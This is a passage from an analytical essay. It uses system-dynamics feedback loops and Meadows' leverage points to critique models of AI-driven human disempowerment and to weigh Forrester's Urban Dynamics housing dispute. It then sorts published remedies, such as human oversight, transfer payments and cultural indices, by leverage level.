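The forgetting rates have some basis in data. Park and colleagues fitted β in four fields, including endoscopy and aviation, but each time to a single measured decline, which any equation with an adjustable rate could match. Their larger test uses 102 average mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these scores closely, with an R² of 0.946. However, it uses each country's internet adoption as *D*, so the test provides little evidence about AI. It also leaves out the second equation, and with it the link from lost capability to more delegation that the loop needs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the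 existence of a threshold.

The paper also overstates how hard recovery would be. It estimates that people with no capability would need about 2,000 time units without AI to get halfway back, but solving the equation with the same values gives about 92, because learning speeds up as capability returns. The paper's separate analysis of recovery times gives 78 for the same ε. The paper also reports that when *K* is 0.9, doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability", but this means capability ends at 0.31 instead of 0.16, so people still lose most of it.

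The second model, by Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, follows human cognition (*H*), the quality of the data that people and AI produce (*Q*) and the capability of AI models (*M*):

d*H*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*<sub>H</sub>

d*Q*/d*t* = *cH* − *dA* + *r*<sub>Q</sub>

d*M*/d*t* = *eQ* − *fS* + *r*<sub>M</sub>

*u* is the share of thinking that people leave to AI. *A* and *S* represent contamination by AI-generated material, and both grow in proportion to *uM*. The *r* terms are outside help, such as education or better data selection, and the other letters are constants. The paper describes a loop in which human thinking improves data, data improves models, and models affect human thinking. It reports that the system tips from joint improvement into decline when *u* passes a critical value.

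The equations do not support this, because *M* does not appear in the first one, so models never affect human thinking and the loop stays open. The loops that do exist are balancing. For example, better models produce more AI-generated material, which lowers the quality of data and then of models. For any fixed *u* above zero, the equations have exactly one resting point, and it is stable. Raising *u* lowers that point smoothly, and the paper's threshold is only where the data-quality curve bends most sharply. The authors present the equations as a conceptual model and did not fit them to data.

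Marking each arrow as positive or negative and closing the loops would have exposed this problem before anyone ran a simulation. Park and colleagues also hold AI's capability fixed as delegation changes, whereas Wu and colleagues let capability change with people's reliance on AI fixed. A model of the full loop would have to let both capability and reliance change.

### Finding the dominant loop

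A realistic model may contain hundreds of loops. Modellers use loop dominance analysis to find which one drives the model's behaviour at a given moment. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback* (2020) divides the methods into eigenvalue analysis and pathway approaches. Eigenvalue analysis measures how much the model's growth rates change when a loop becomes slightly stronger or weaker, a finer version of removing links one by one. In *Loop Eigenvalue Elasticity Analysis*, Kampmann and Oliva (2006) tested the method on three models and found that its usefulness depended on the kind of model.

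Pathway approaches trace how each variable affects the next while the simulation runs. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) bases a recent example, Loops that Matter, on how experienced modellers trace the causes of a model's behaviour. Every arrow gets a link score for how much the cause is contributing to the effect at that moment, and in which direction. Multiplying the link scores around a loop gives the loop score. *LoopX* (2019) explains that modellers then compare the loop scores to see which loop dominates. If three loops scored 6, 2 and −2, for instance, the first would account for 60 per cent of the total, ignoring signs.

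The dominant loop can change during a simulation. In Park and colleagues' second equation, if there is no social pressure and AI stays ahead of people by a constant amount, delegation grows in proportion to *D*(1 − *D*). At first, each increase in delegation speeds up the next one. Once people delegate half their tasks, the shrinking number of remaining tasks slows the growth, and a balancing loop dominates. A policy aimed at the reinforcing loop would have the most effect before that point.

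For this reason, nobody can pick out the important loops by looking at a diagram. *Finding the Loops that Matter* shows that they can change from one moment of a simulation to the next and can't be identified from the model's structure alone. The original scores also became very large as a stock approached equilibrium, a problem that Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein (2023) corrected in *Improving Loops that Matter*. According to Hayward and Roach in *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, modellers have been slow to adopt any of these methods, partly because the measures are hard to interpret.

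A group without a working simulation can still roughly test its diagram. It can guess a low and a high strength for each link, repeat the calculation with different combinations, and keep only the conclusions that hold for most of them.

### What gradual scenarios leave out

No method can find a loop that the modeller never drew. Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues' paper, include only feedback that makes risks worse and leave out the social responses that could slow or redirect them.

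He describes several such mechanisms. People act on their interpretation of events, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. They also organise: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Early choices, such as railway gauges, can become hard to reverse. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so its effects may diverge between them. Some people become attached to AI companions, while others resist AI because they feel it threatens their freedom.

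The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument is largely about existing balancing loops that AI would weaken, including strikes and protests. But they say much less about new balancing loops that the spread of AI could create. For example, if many skilled workers lose their jobs at once, they may organise while employers and politicians still need them.

Two of Jedlička's mechanisms, attachment to AI companions and early choices that are hard to reverse, could speed up disempowerment rather than slow it. He also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so the fact that people resist doesn't show that resistance works. In the three-system example, a backlash would have to raise every system's self-correction from 0.3 to more than 0.4 a year before misalignment began to fall.

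To answer the criticism, a scenario would need to have branching paths instead of a single decline and state the conditions under which each mechanism becomes decisive. Jedlička admits that he offers no systematic procedure for building one, but a loop diagram can supply part of that procedure. For a backlash, the group would draw links from job losses to anger, to organisation, to new rules, and back to job losses. It would then estimate the delay at each step and compare the total with how long workers will keep their bargaining power. If the rules take ten years and the bargaining power lasts five, this balancing loop acts too late.

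### Signs of a bad diagram

A diagram without delays cannot show whether a correction would arrive in time, and it makes a court ruling look as fast as a software update. If every arrow leads to more harm, the group has probably overlooked the people who would object, adapt or profit from fixing the problem. It should look for at least one balancing loop for every reinforcing loop, and give a reason if it finds none.

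Links that nobody could measure are also a warning sign. An arrow from "AI power" to "loss of human meaning" may express a real worry, but no observation could show that the link is weak or absent. The group can delete it or replace it with something narrower, such as the share of benefit refusals that a caseworker overturns. A conjectured link can stay if the group can say what evidence would change its grade.

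## Checking that the push goes in the right direction

A group can find an influential part of its diagram and still push it the wrong way. Meadows' teacher Forrester, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) engineer who founded system dynamics, warned of this in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971). He argued that a social system has only a few places where a change makes much difference, and that most people look elsewhere. He thought that someone who did find one of these places would probably push it in the harmful direction if they relied on intuition.

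Forrester's best-known example was low-cost housing. He thought decaying American cities should have less of it. Meadows agreed, but the government's housing experts did not. Whether building homes for poor people helps or hurts them depends on a handful of assumptions, which makes the dispute useful to anyone choosing an intervention.

### Why intuition misleads

People learn about cause and effect from simple systems. Someone who touches a hot stove gets burned there and then. In a city or a company, the cause of a problem may lie years back and in a different department, but people usually find a plausible cause close to the symptom. Forrester thought most policies achieve little because they act on that apparent cause, which is often just another symptom. He also thought policies that help in the short run usually do harm in the long run. Voters and managers see the short-run benefit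 first, so they may repeat the harmful policy as the trouble grows.

Forrester first saw this in companies. His team interviewed managers at firms that were losing customers or had unstable employment, and put the policies the managers described into a computer model. In many cases these policies were enough to produce the trouble, although the managers blamed outside forces.

Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson give an example of policy resistance from policing in *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*. When police move against an illegal drug market, supply falls and prices rise, which makes selling drugs more profitable and attracts new dealers. By itself, this balancing loop can cancel the benefit of the policing, wasting the effort, but would not normally leave more dealers than before. For the policy to be worse than doing nothing, something else has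 to happen too, such as users stealing more to pay the higher prices.

Forrester's world model, built for a 1970 conference, contains several apparent reversals. In one run, better technology cuts the use of natural resources by 75 per cent. Industry no longer runs short of materials, so it grows until it causes a pollution crisis, and the population falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. Forrester concluded that the world should restrain both industrialisation and food production. The run he offered as an alternative to catastrophe reduces normal food production by 20 per cent.

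Acting on that result would have been very dangerous if the model was wrong. In its basic run, a declining quality of life stops population growth by 2020, but the real population was still growing then and passed 8 billion in 2022. Forrester called the model a beginning, and a policy of growing less food needs much stronger evidence than that.

### A city in nine stocks

Forrester's book *Urban Dynamics* (1969) grew out of conversations with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston who joined MIT in 1968. The book models a city with a fixed area of land and nine stocks, made up of three ages of business, three grades of housing and three groups of people. The groups are managers and professionals, workers, and the "underemployed", who include unemployed people and those in unskilled or marginal jobs.

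Businesses employ fewer people as they age. Managers' premium housing normally passes to workers after about 30 years, and workers' housing passes to the underemployed after about 50, according to The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer from the Computer* (1971). The city grows for a century until it runs out of land. Construction then slows, but existing buildings keep ageing, so jobs disappear while cheap housing accumulates. The city eventually settles into stagnation, with many underemployed people.

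Migration links the stocks. *Diagrammatic Abstractions* (Ulak, 2023) reproduces a diagram from the book that shows five influences on how attractive the city is to underemployed people elsewhere: housing, jobs, public spending, the chance of moving up into the working class, and whether the city has a low-cost housing programme. If one of these improves, people move in until another gets bad enough to stop them. Forrester inferred that no city can stay much better or worse than the rest of the country for any class of people.

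Forrester tested four common programmes and then his own alternative. Jarzynka (2006) reran the demolition policy in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*. Shellard (1971) also describes the policy's effects in a review of *Urban Dynamics*.

| Programme | What the model assumes | Result over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The government employs underemployed people or takes them to jobs outside the city | More people can move up at first, but many newcomers arrive and local taxes rise |
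| Training | 5 per cent of the underemployed become skilled workers each year, at no cost to the city | Newcomers take up almost all of the gain, and workers compete harder for jobs and homes |
| Financial aid | Outside money improves schools, health care and welfare | The underemployed population rises by 8 per cent, and the number of underemployed people per available job by 9 per cent |
| Low-cost housing | The city plans homes for 5 per cent of the underemployed each year, but shortages of land and labour limit it to 2.5 per cent | Fewer new businesses open, the tax base shrinks and demand for cheap housing grows |
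| Demolition | The city removes 5 per cent of underemployed housing each year and gives the land to industry | Businesses and the working population grow, unemployment falls, and the remaining cheap homes become more crowded |

Low-cost housing comes out worst because it attracts people who need jobs, takes land that workplaces could use, and raises the taxes that businesses pay. Demolition reverses these effects. Forrester considered a shortage of cheap homes essential to the recovery, because it would stop newcomers from absorbing the gains. He said a city could do this without driving out its present low-income residents, since many would move up into better jobs.

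The demolition rate is high. If no ageing homes replaced those lost, removing 5 per cent a year would leave only about 8 per cent of the original stock after 50 years.

### The assumptions that decide the sign

An example separates two of the model's assumptions. Suppose a city has 150 low-income workers and 100 jobs for them, or 1.5 workers per job. The city builds ten homes, each for one worker, on land that could otherwise hold a workshop with five jobs.

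| Who moves in | What the land would otherwise hold | Workers per job |
|---|---|---|
| Ten newcomers | Five jobs | 160 / 95 = 1.68 |
| Ten newcomers | Nothing | 160 / 100 = 1.60 |
| Ten current residents | Five jobs | 150 / 95 = 1.58 |
| Ten current residents | Nothing | 150 / 100 = 1.50 |

In the last case, ten people live in better homes and nobody's job prospects suffer. Whether the programme does harm therefore depends on who moves in and what else would have used the land.

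Forrester assumed that newcomers would respond strongly to new housing. In his model, the existence of a housing programme can triple the city's pull on underemployed people, on top of the pull of the homes themselves. Jarzynka gives several reasons to doubt this. Federal money goes to most cities, so it gives none of them much advantage. Waiting lists are long, and people who already live in the city are more likely to get the cheapest vacant homes. But when she removed the extra pull from the model, the results hardly changed.

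Another of Jarzynka's changes made more difference. Forrester's stagnant city has more cheap homes than poor households, so demolition does poor people little harm and extra construction helps them little. But his count includes homes that nobody could live in. Jarzynka moved these into a separate stock, which revealed a housing shortage, and limited demolition to them. The benefits of demolition then almost disappeared. Building workers' housing relieved overcrowding but still raised unemployment, as in Forrester's version.

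Jarzynka admits that she began with a bias against the model because her grandmother had lived in public housing for 22 years, but she concluded that her changes mostly reinforce it. Her conclusion deserves some weight, but her version isn't an independent test because it keeps most of Forrester's structure, including the competition between homes and businesses for land.

*An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (Rider, 1972) modelled the city's housing market, starting from Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* but using New York's own data on homes, rents and costs. In the model, restricting construction and demolishing more slums drove poor people out, as Forrester had found, but had little effect on jobs or on people's chances of moving up, which were supposed to be the benefits.

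Detroit raises doubts about the assumption that businesses will fill cleared land. The city built little public housing and set aside large areas for industry, but car makers moved to places with cheaper labour, and by the 1990s it had 60,000 empty lots. Jarzynka could reproduce this pattern in the model by making workers and managers more reluctant to live in a city with many poor residents. She took this as a sign that the model is robust. But a mayor can't use the model to predict whether cleared land will fill with factories or stay empty if the answer depends on a single curve that nobody has measured.

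The model also leaves out the suburbs, where many wealthier residents and businesses had gone. Ulak reports that officials at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) raised this problem. Without suburbs, the model can't show whether demolition creates jobs or merely moves them across the city boundary, or what happens to the people who leave. Ulak also found that Forrester's book cites no literature for his assumptions.

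His measure of success favours the city over its poor residents. A city can improve its ratio of workers to jobs by making poor people leave, even if they are worse off elsewhere. The measure also misses benefits unrelated to work. About a third of public housing is for older people, who need an affordable home more than a better job.

Forrester's account of migration also weakens his conclusion. If people stop arriving once the city is no more attractive than other places, a housing programme leaves poor residents with better housing, worse job prospects and about the same quality of life overall. This counts as harm only if we ignore the better housing. And if every city builds at once, no city becomes more attractive than the others, so the migration that defeats the programme may not happen.

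### Lowell, Concord and Meadows' verdict

In October 1972, HUD gave Forrester's group about $210,000 to test the model and apply it to Lowell, a former mill town in Massachusetts with 12 per cent unemployment. Alfeld, who worked on the project, recalls in *Urban dynamics*, a 1995 retrospective, that HUD's expert committee rejected any relationship in the model that lacked published evidence. When the modellers asked for alternative hypotheses to test, HUD answered, correctly, that its failure to correct a weak hypothesis was not evidence for that hypothesis.

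Forrester replied in 1973 that the objections applied the standards of other kinds of modelling. He had already argued more broadly in his 1971 paper that everyone who makes a law relies on some model, usually a vague one in their head, and that a computer model at least makes the assumptions visible. In his experience, people describe the parts of a system fairly accurately but misjudge what the parts will do together, so collecting more data won't solve the problem. This is a good argument for building a model, but it doesn't justify demolishing homes when the predicted benefit depends on assumptions that nobody has measured.

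Lowell's leaders were more interested than HUD. They encouraged businesses to renovate, enforced the building code to slow the decay of housing, and protected industrial land. The town used an empty factory as a high school for a year, but the school board declined to buy the building cheaply so that industry could have it. Six months later, Wang bought the factory and moved 1,000 jobs there. Alfeld is sure the model helped but concedes that nobody could separate its influence from everything else happening in the town.

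Lowell didn't test the most disputed recommendation. Months before the grant, its council had rejected a plan to clear slum housing for a road and shops, after residents protested. HUD never extended the contract.

The nearby town of Concord used the same reasoning to stop growth. It bought land that developers wanted and limited the expansion of its utilities. Between 1970 and 1990, its population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a three-bedroom house went from $42,500 to more than $300,000. Limiting housing did what the model predicted. Homeowners could call this a success because they kept their quiet town and made a large profit, but most young families could no longer afford to move there.

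In her 1999 essay, Meadows agreed with Forrester that the less subsidised housing a city has, the better off the city and its low-income residents are. She added that people had derided Forrester for this view, and that one city after another was by then tearing down its subsidised housing projects.

The demolitions suggest that many projects were in terrible condition, but they don't show that Forrester was right about cities gaining from having fewer cheap homes. HOPE VI, the federal programme behind many of them, targeted severely run-down projects and aimed to replace them with mixed-income housing. By mid-2003, it had demolished 76,393 homes or scheduled them for demolition, and had built or renovated 44,871. When Jarzynka simulated a similar programme, Forrester's model showed almost no change, and her version of it showed higher unemployment.

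Forrester was right that a housing programme can affect jobs through migration and land use, and that planners should check for this. But nobody has shown that he was right about whether such a programme helps or harms poor people overall. *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension*, a 2020 conference paper, notes that system dynamics researchers have shown little interest in testing the model. The paper's comparison of the model with cities in the United States and developing countries challenges Forrester's assumptions.

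### A test for any proposal

The dispute suggests three questions to ask about a proposal before supporting it:

- Who will adapt to it, including people outside the diagram?
- How long will they take, compared with how soon the benefits arrive?
- Which assumption, if it were false, would turn a benefit into harm, or harm into a benefit?

To answer the last question, the group can reverse one assumption at a time and work out the result again, as in the example of the ten homes. If reversing an assumption changes the sign of the result, the group should look for evidence about that assumption before refining anything else. In the housing case, a survey of where new tenants had lived before would have been more useful than another simulation.

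If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the group can look for a version of the proposal that is safe either way. Jarzynka also simulated vouchers that help poor households rent existing private homes. With vouchers for 2 per cent of the underemployed each year, neither model showed any harm to employment. The benefits were small, but a city could start with vouchers without first deciding who was right about housing.

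### Payments that replace wages

If AI takes over paid work, a natural first response is for the government to tax the companies that profit and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of protecting people away from the economy and onto the state, just as the state stops needing the taxes on their wages.

Households could lose bargaining power as their share of public revenue falls. Suppose they supply 70 of every 100 units of revenue. A tax strike by a tenth of them, with average incomes, would cost the government 7 units. If households supplied only 10 units, the same strike would cost it 1.

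Several groups would adapt to the payments. Politicians might listen more to the companies that fund the budget, and those companies could threaten to move abroad. Workers might resist automation less if they knew they would still have an income. But some recipients would have more time and security for politics than they had as employees, which could increase their influence.

The delays fit Forrester's warning about short-term gains. The money arrives within a month, and poverty falls at once. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes might take decades to stop listening to them, because the same parties, courts and habits would remain. Anyone evaluating the scheme after three years would probably find it a success.

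Whether transfers increase or reduce people's influence depends mostly on what would happen without the payments. If AI is going to eliminate wages anyway, it will also eliminate the taxes on them. Refusing to pay people would then leave them without an income and give them no extra influence over the budget. Compared with that, a transfer probably increases their influence, since hungry people find it hard to organise. But it could reduce their influence compared with a policy that kept them in paid work or gave them shares in AI companies, particularly if the promise of payments persuaded voters to give up such a policy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against relying on transfers alone than against paying them.

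The argument also assumes that governments listen to people because they need their taxes. Oil states offer the best-known evidence, and political scientists disagree about it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He suggested that low taxes and generous public spending weaken the demand for democracy. He also suggested that oil money pays for security forces, and that oil economies move fewer people into the industrial and service jobs that make them more likely to press for democracy.

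Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil, so comparing the two can mislead. When they followed individual countries over long periods, they found that greater reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with more authoritarian government. In many of their tests, it was associated with slightly less authoritarian government.

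Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered them in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder the move from dictatorship to democracy only after governments took control of that money. The finding fits the idea that revenue makes rulers independent of their citizens, but it rests on a few decades of data, mostly from countries that were already authoritarian.

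These studies provide little evidence about established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is. A democracy that already had strong courts and free elections when it introduced transfers might resemble Norway more than Saudi Arabia.

Oil states still need soldiers and officials who will obey. AI could remove that need too, so evidence that oil revenue is harmless wouldn't show that AI revenue is. Many governments also own their oil, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems, and those companies are often in another country. If a government lives on taxing them, both it and its citizens may lose influence.

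A group could use the grades from its loop diagram to mark the link from tax revenue to responsive government as plausible. The size of a transfer payment and how it keeps up with prices would affect how well it prevents poverty, but wouldn't determine who has power over the government that pays it. The group could support transfers as protection against poverty while recording their effect on human influence as uncertain. It could then track the share of public revenue that comes from households, and whether governments become less responsive to voters as that share falls.

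## Sorting the proposed remedies by level

Transfer payments are one of many proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment. The same kind of measure can appear in several places on Meadows' list, so anyone comparing remedies by level needs a rule for assigning levels.

### Three places for a tax

Meadows put taxes in general at level 12. Later in the same essay, she described pollution taxes as a way to strengthen a balancing loop (level 8), and progressive income tax and inheritance tax as ways to weaken a reinforcing loop (level 7).

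All three are legally taxes, but they affect the feedback loops differently. A higher sales tax moves more money to the government without changing the loops. A pollution tax charges a factory more the more it pollutes, which pushes pollution back down. A progressive tax acts on the loop in which a large fortune earns returns that make it larger, by taking a bigger share of those returns as the fortune grows.

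The group should therefore classify a remedy by the mechanism its supporters expect it to work through, whatever its legal form. Before anyone knows the result, the group writes in one sentence which part of its loop diagram the remedy changes first, and gives the remedy that part's level. Only the first change counts, because supporters of almost any remedy hope it will eventually change society's values, and counting that later change would put almost every remedy at level 2.

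Level 5 is better kept for remedies in which the prohibition, duty or right is itself the protection, such as a right to have a person make the final decision, and level 4 for remedies that change who writes the rules. Sorting by legal form would put most public remedies at level 5, since most of them need a law.

Other classifications sort policies by instrument or by target. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes one that separates economic instruments, regulations, information tools, rights and institutions. It would put all three of Meadows' taxes in the same category. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* sorts policies by whom they target, from chip manufacturers to end users. This helps a legislator who is deciding whom to regulate, but it doesn't show which loop the regulation would change.

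### Ten remedies from 2025

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy: measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole social systems with people. They did not assign levels, so the levels below come from applying the rule.

| Remedy | Level | Loop it touches | Who could enact it | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of human influence, such as AI's share of GDP | 6 | Gives voters and officials the signal that balancing loops need | Statistics offices | The figures worsen for years and no policy changes |
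| Mandated human oversight of critical decisions | 5 | Keeps institutions dependent on human judgement | Legislatures, regulators | Reviewers approve recommendations without reading the files |
| Limits on AI systems owning assets or trading | 7 | Stops returns on AI-owned assets from buying more assets | Legislatures, ideally in many countries at once | AI systems control the same assets through companies or people who own them on paper |
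| Progressive taxes on AI revenue, to pay people and subsidise human work | 12 | Replaces lost income but leaves the adoption loop running | Legislatures | Firms report the revenue abroad, or the subsidised jobs disappear anyway |
| Cultural norms that favour human influence | 2 | Weakens the demand that drives adoption | Nobody directly, though schools, unions and religious groups can promote them | People endorse the norms in surveys and choose the automated service |
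| Faster, more representative democratic processes | 9 | Shortens the delay between a harm and the political response | Legislatures, or voters by referendum | Laws pass sooner, but still after the harmful practice has spread |
| AI outputs that people can understand | 6 | Lets people notice errors and object | Regulators, courts | People need another AI system to contest a decision |
| AI delegates that argue for a person's interests | 8 | Helps people's objections keep pace with automated institutions | Developers, public agencies | Delegates take positions that their users reject after studying the issue |
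| Forecasting tools, such as markets where people bet on a policy's effects | 6 | Brings warnings forward | Governments, research funders | The forecasts are accurate and officials ignore them |
| System-wide alignment | 3 | Could reach every loop, by clarifying what economies and states are for | Researchers first, then governments | Researchers still have no agreed test of whether an economy serves people |

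System-wide alignment can only loosely be assigned a level, because Kulveit and colleagues present it as a field that still needs fundamental research. They say there is still no compelling vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. If the research succeeded, it would take effect at level 3. Their list also includes making institutions "more robust to human obsolescence", which is an aim without a mechanism, so it can't be sorted until someone proposes a way to achieve it.

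"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that limits on AI's influence will serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits usually give up something valuable, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get round them. A company may hand decisions to AI even if the law forbids it. Countries that adopt the limits may also fall behind those that don't, until the most powerful economies are the ones where people have the least influence. The paper still argues that stopgaps could be important steps towards something more durable.

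This group contains human oversight (level 5), ownership limits (level 7), taxes (level 12) and cultural norms (level 2). Meadows' ranking would make a change in norms one of the strongest options, but Kulveit and colleagues put it among the measures that mainly buy time. If they are right, a remedy's level is a poor predictor of whether it will last.

The signs of failure in the table concern outcomes because compliance can improve while the harm moves elsewhere. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes how developers could respond to rules that sort AI systems by risk by splitting up or relabelling a high-risk system to stay below the legal threshold. Paz argues from the general behaviour of complex systems and offers no data on how often developers do this. A British case shows why it isn't enough to check that people are involved. An automated system flagged around 200,000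 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, claimants had no meaningful way to contest this because front-line staff also relied on the system's output.

### Proposals from 2026

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural disempowerment may be harder to notice than other kinds. People can tell when they lose a job, but because culture shapes what they want, they may not experience a change in their preferences as a loss. Sahoo therefore argues that remedies that wait for people to object, such as boycotts and public consultations, are insufficient, and proposes a system that acts before companies deploy new cultural applications of AI.

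| Remedy | Level | What it changes first | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An index of human influence on culture, with quarterly company reports | 6 | Regulators and the public see the trend | Companies report on time and nobody uses the reports |
| Compulsory review when part of the index falls quickly | 8 | A decline triggers a correction | Reviews end without changes |
| Citizens' assemblies whose decisions bind regulators | 4 | Citizens chosen by lot help write the rules | Organised interests control the agenda |
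| Approval before companies deploy a new class of application | 9 | New uses wait for the assemblies to catch up | Companies present new uses as old ones |
| Licensing payments to human creators | 12 | Money moves to creators | Creators are paid but lose their audience |
| A ban on designs that exploit people's need for company | 5 | Developers lose a design option | Users become just as dependent on permitted designs |
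| A transnational body that gets countries to recognise each other's standards | 7 | Strict countries lose less business to lax ones | Developers move to countries outside the agreement |

The index is a weighted average of four measures: people's share of widely consumed works, their share of decisions about what others see, the share of social time people spend with each other instead of with AI, and the diversity of AI-generated culture compared with human culture. Because the index is an average, a gain in one measure can hide a loss in another. For example, if the four weights are equal, the index stays the same when the social share falls from 90 to 70 per cent and diversity rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

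Sahoo avoids this problem by basing the reviews on each measure separately. A review begins when one of them falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months, and the companies responsible then carry the burden of proof. But a slow decline could go unreviewed. If the limit were 5 points, a measure could fall by 4 points a year and lose 40 points in ten years. Only the proposal's separate warning thresholds could detect this, and each country or region sets its own.

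Another difficulty, which Sahoo acknowledges, is that the assemblies might legitimately choose more AI participation in culture, and the index would record that choice as a loss of human influence.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, which covers all kinds of power, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. By this they mean that the systems already shape decisions as institutions do, and they do not claim that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. They model their proposal on the United States constitution, which divides power so that each holder can check the others. They suggest eight mechanisms, the first four dispersed and the rest centralised.

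| Remedy | Level | What it changes first | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local vetoes over AI deployment | 5 | Residents decide whether anyone may use a system in their area | Communities approve systems because they can't afford to refuse |
| Open-source, public and private developers side by side | 7 | Being the largest developer brings less further advantage | All of them depend on the same supplier |
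| Human override in high-stakes decisions | 5 | A person has the final say | People almost never use it, even when the system is wrong |
| Expiry dates on AI's authority to decide | 8 | Each renewal is a chance to correct mistakes | Officials renew everything automatically |
| A duty on deployers to act in the interest of those affected | 5 | Deployers may no longer pursue efficiency alone | Courts accept any business reason as sufficient |
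| Oversight bodies that can demand documents and impose sanctions | 8 | Misuse meets a stronger response | Fines cost less than the misuse earns |
| Decisions closed to AI, such as criminal sentencing and asylum | 5 | AI can't replace people in these decisions | Judges copy AI advice into their rulings |
| Public AI infrastructure | 10 | The state and citizens can use AI without going through private companies | Private companies end up running it |

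National legislatures could enact most of the 2026 remedies, but the transnational body would need an agreement between governments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, because the mechanisms require a government that can share power.

### How the remedies spread

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (levels 12 to 10) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
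| Feedbacks (levels 9 to 7) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Design (levels 6 to 4) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Intent (levels 3 to 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Four-fifths of the 25 remedies concern feedbacks or design. The remedies come from only three works, so the figures can't represent the whole field. They also give equal weight to a worldwide regulatory body and a prediction market.

None of the remedies is a buffer (level 11). One possible buffer would be a reserve of caseworkers at the welfare office who decide some claims without the AI system, so that the office could still function if it had to switch the system off.

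### Where two sorters would disagree

Human oversight is the hardest remedy to place. It belongs at level 5 if its purpose is to leave the final decision with a person, but it is a balancing loop at level 8 if its purpose is to catch the system's errors. The group would test oversight for the first purpose by checking whether reviewers make up their own minds, and could test it for the second by planting errors in test cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

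The tax on AI revenue is at level 12 because Kulveit and colleagues want to use the money for redistribution and subsidies. Since they also want the tax to be progressive, another sorter could follow Meadows and choose level 7, because the tax would slow the growth of the largest companies. The group could sort the tax and the spending separately. The level of the duty on deployers depends on where the sorter draws the system's boundary, because the duty changes a company's goal (level 3) but is only a rule within the wider economy (level 5).

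Published classifications differ too. In the online AI safety essay *From Intelligence to Wisdom*, s1m0n sorts interventions into parameters, feedback, design and intent. s1m0n counts audits as parameters, because they add a buffer of safety, and puts transparency under feedback, whereas Abson and colleagues put information flows under design. s1m0n also notes that a single regulation can span several groups, for example by requiring both transparency and technical standards. The provisions of such a law are better sorted one by one.

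Some disagreements begin with the diagnosis, before anyone sorts the remedies. Nabavi and Browne (2022) point out in *Five Ps* that when an AI model misclassifies people, one person may see a fault in the algorithm's settings and another may see a reason to question why anyone built the model. These two people would propose different remedies.

To check agreement, two people should write the mechanism sentences and assign the levels independently. They can then compare their results using Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

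κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two sorters put 17 of the 25 remedies (68 per cent) in the same group. If both used the four groups in the proportions of the table above, they would agree on about 34 per cent by chance. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the sorters use all twelve levels, a weighted kappa can treat a choice between 5 and 6 as a smaller disagreement than one between 5 and 12. The sorters should then discuss the remedies they disagree on, starting with the mechanism sentences. If those sentences differ, the proposal is probably vague.

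### Is AI policy nearly all parameters?

People who apply Meadows' list to AI often claim that current policy is at the bottom of it. *The Hierarchy of Leverage Points*, an unsigned online article in the You On AI Encyclopedia, puts nearly all current policy responses there, including retraining funds, disclosure mandates and safety standards. Retraining funds and safety standards do fit level 12, the lowest, but a disclosure mandate changes who knows what, which Meadows put at level 6.

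Nabavi and Browne make a more careful version of the claim, arguing that most initiatives for responsible AI adjust algorithms or development processes and leave the system's purpose alone. Their main illustration is a social media company that improves its content moderation but still makes money by maximising engagement, so its models continue to reward inflammatory posts. The example shows how adjusting a parameter can fail, but it can't show what share of initiatives adjust parameters.

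The claim is clearly wrong about the 25 remedies, of which three are parameters. A less generous sorter might also count every remedy that depends mainly on public money or a numerical trigger. That would raise the total only to eight, by adding the forecasting tools, the AI delegates, the research on system-wide alignment, the support for rival developers and the review triggered by a falling index.

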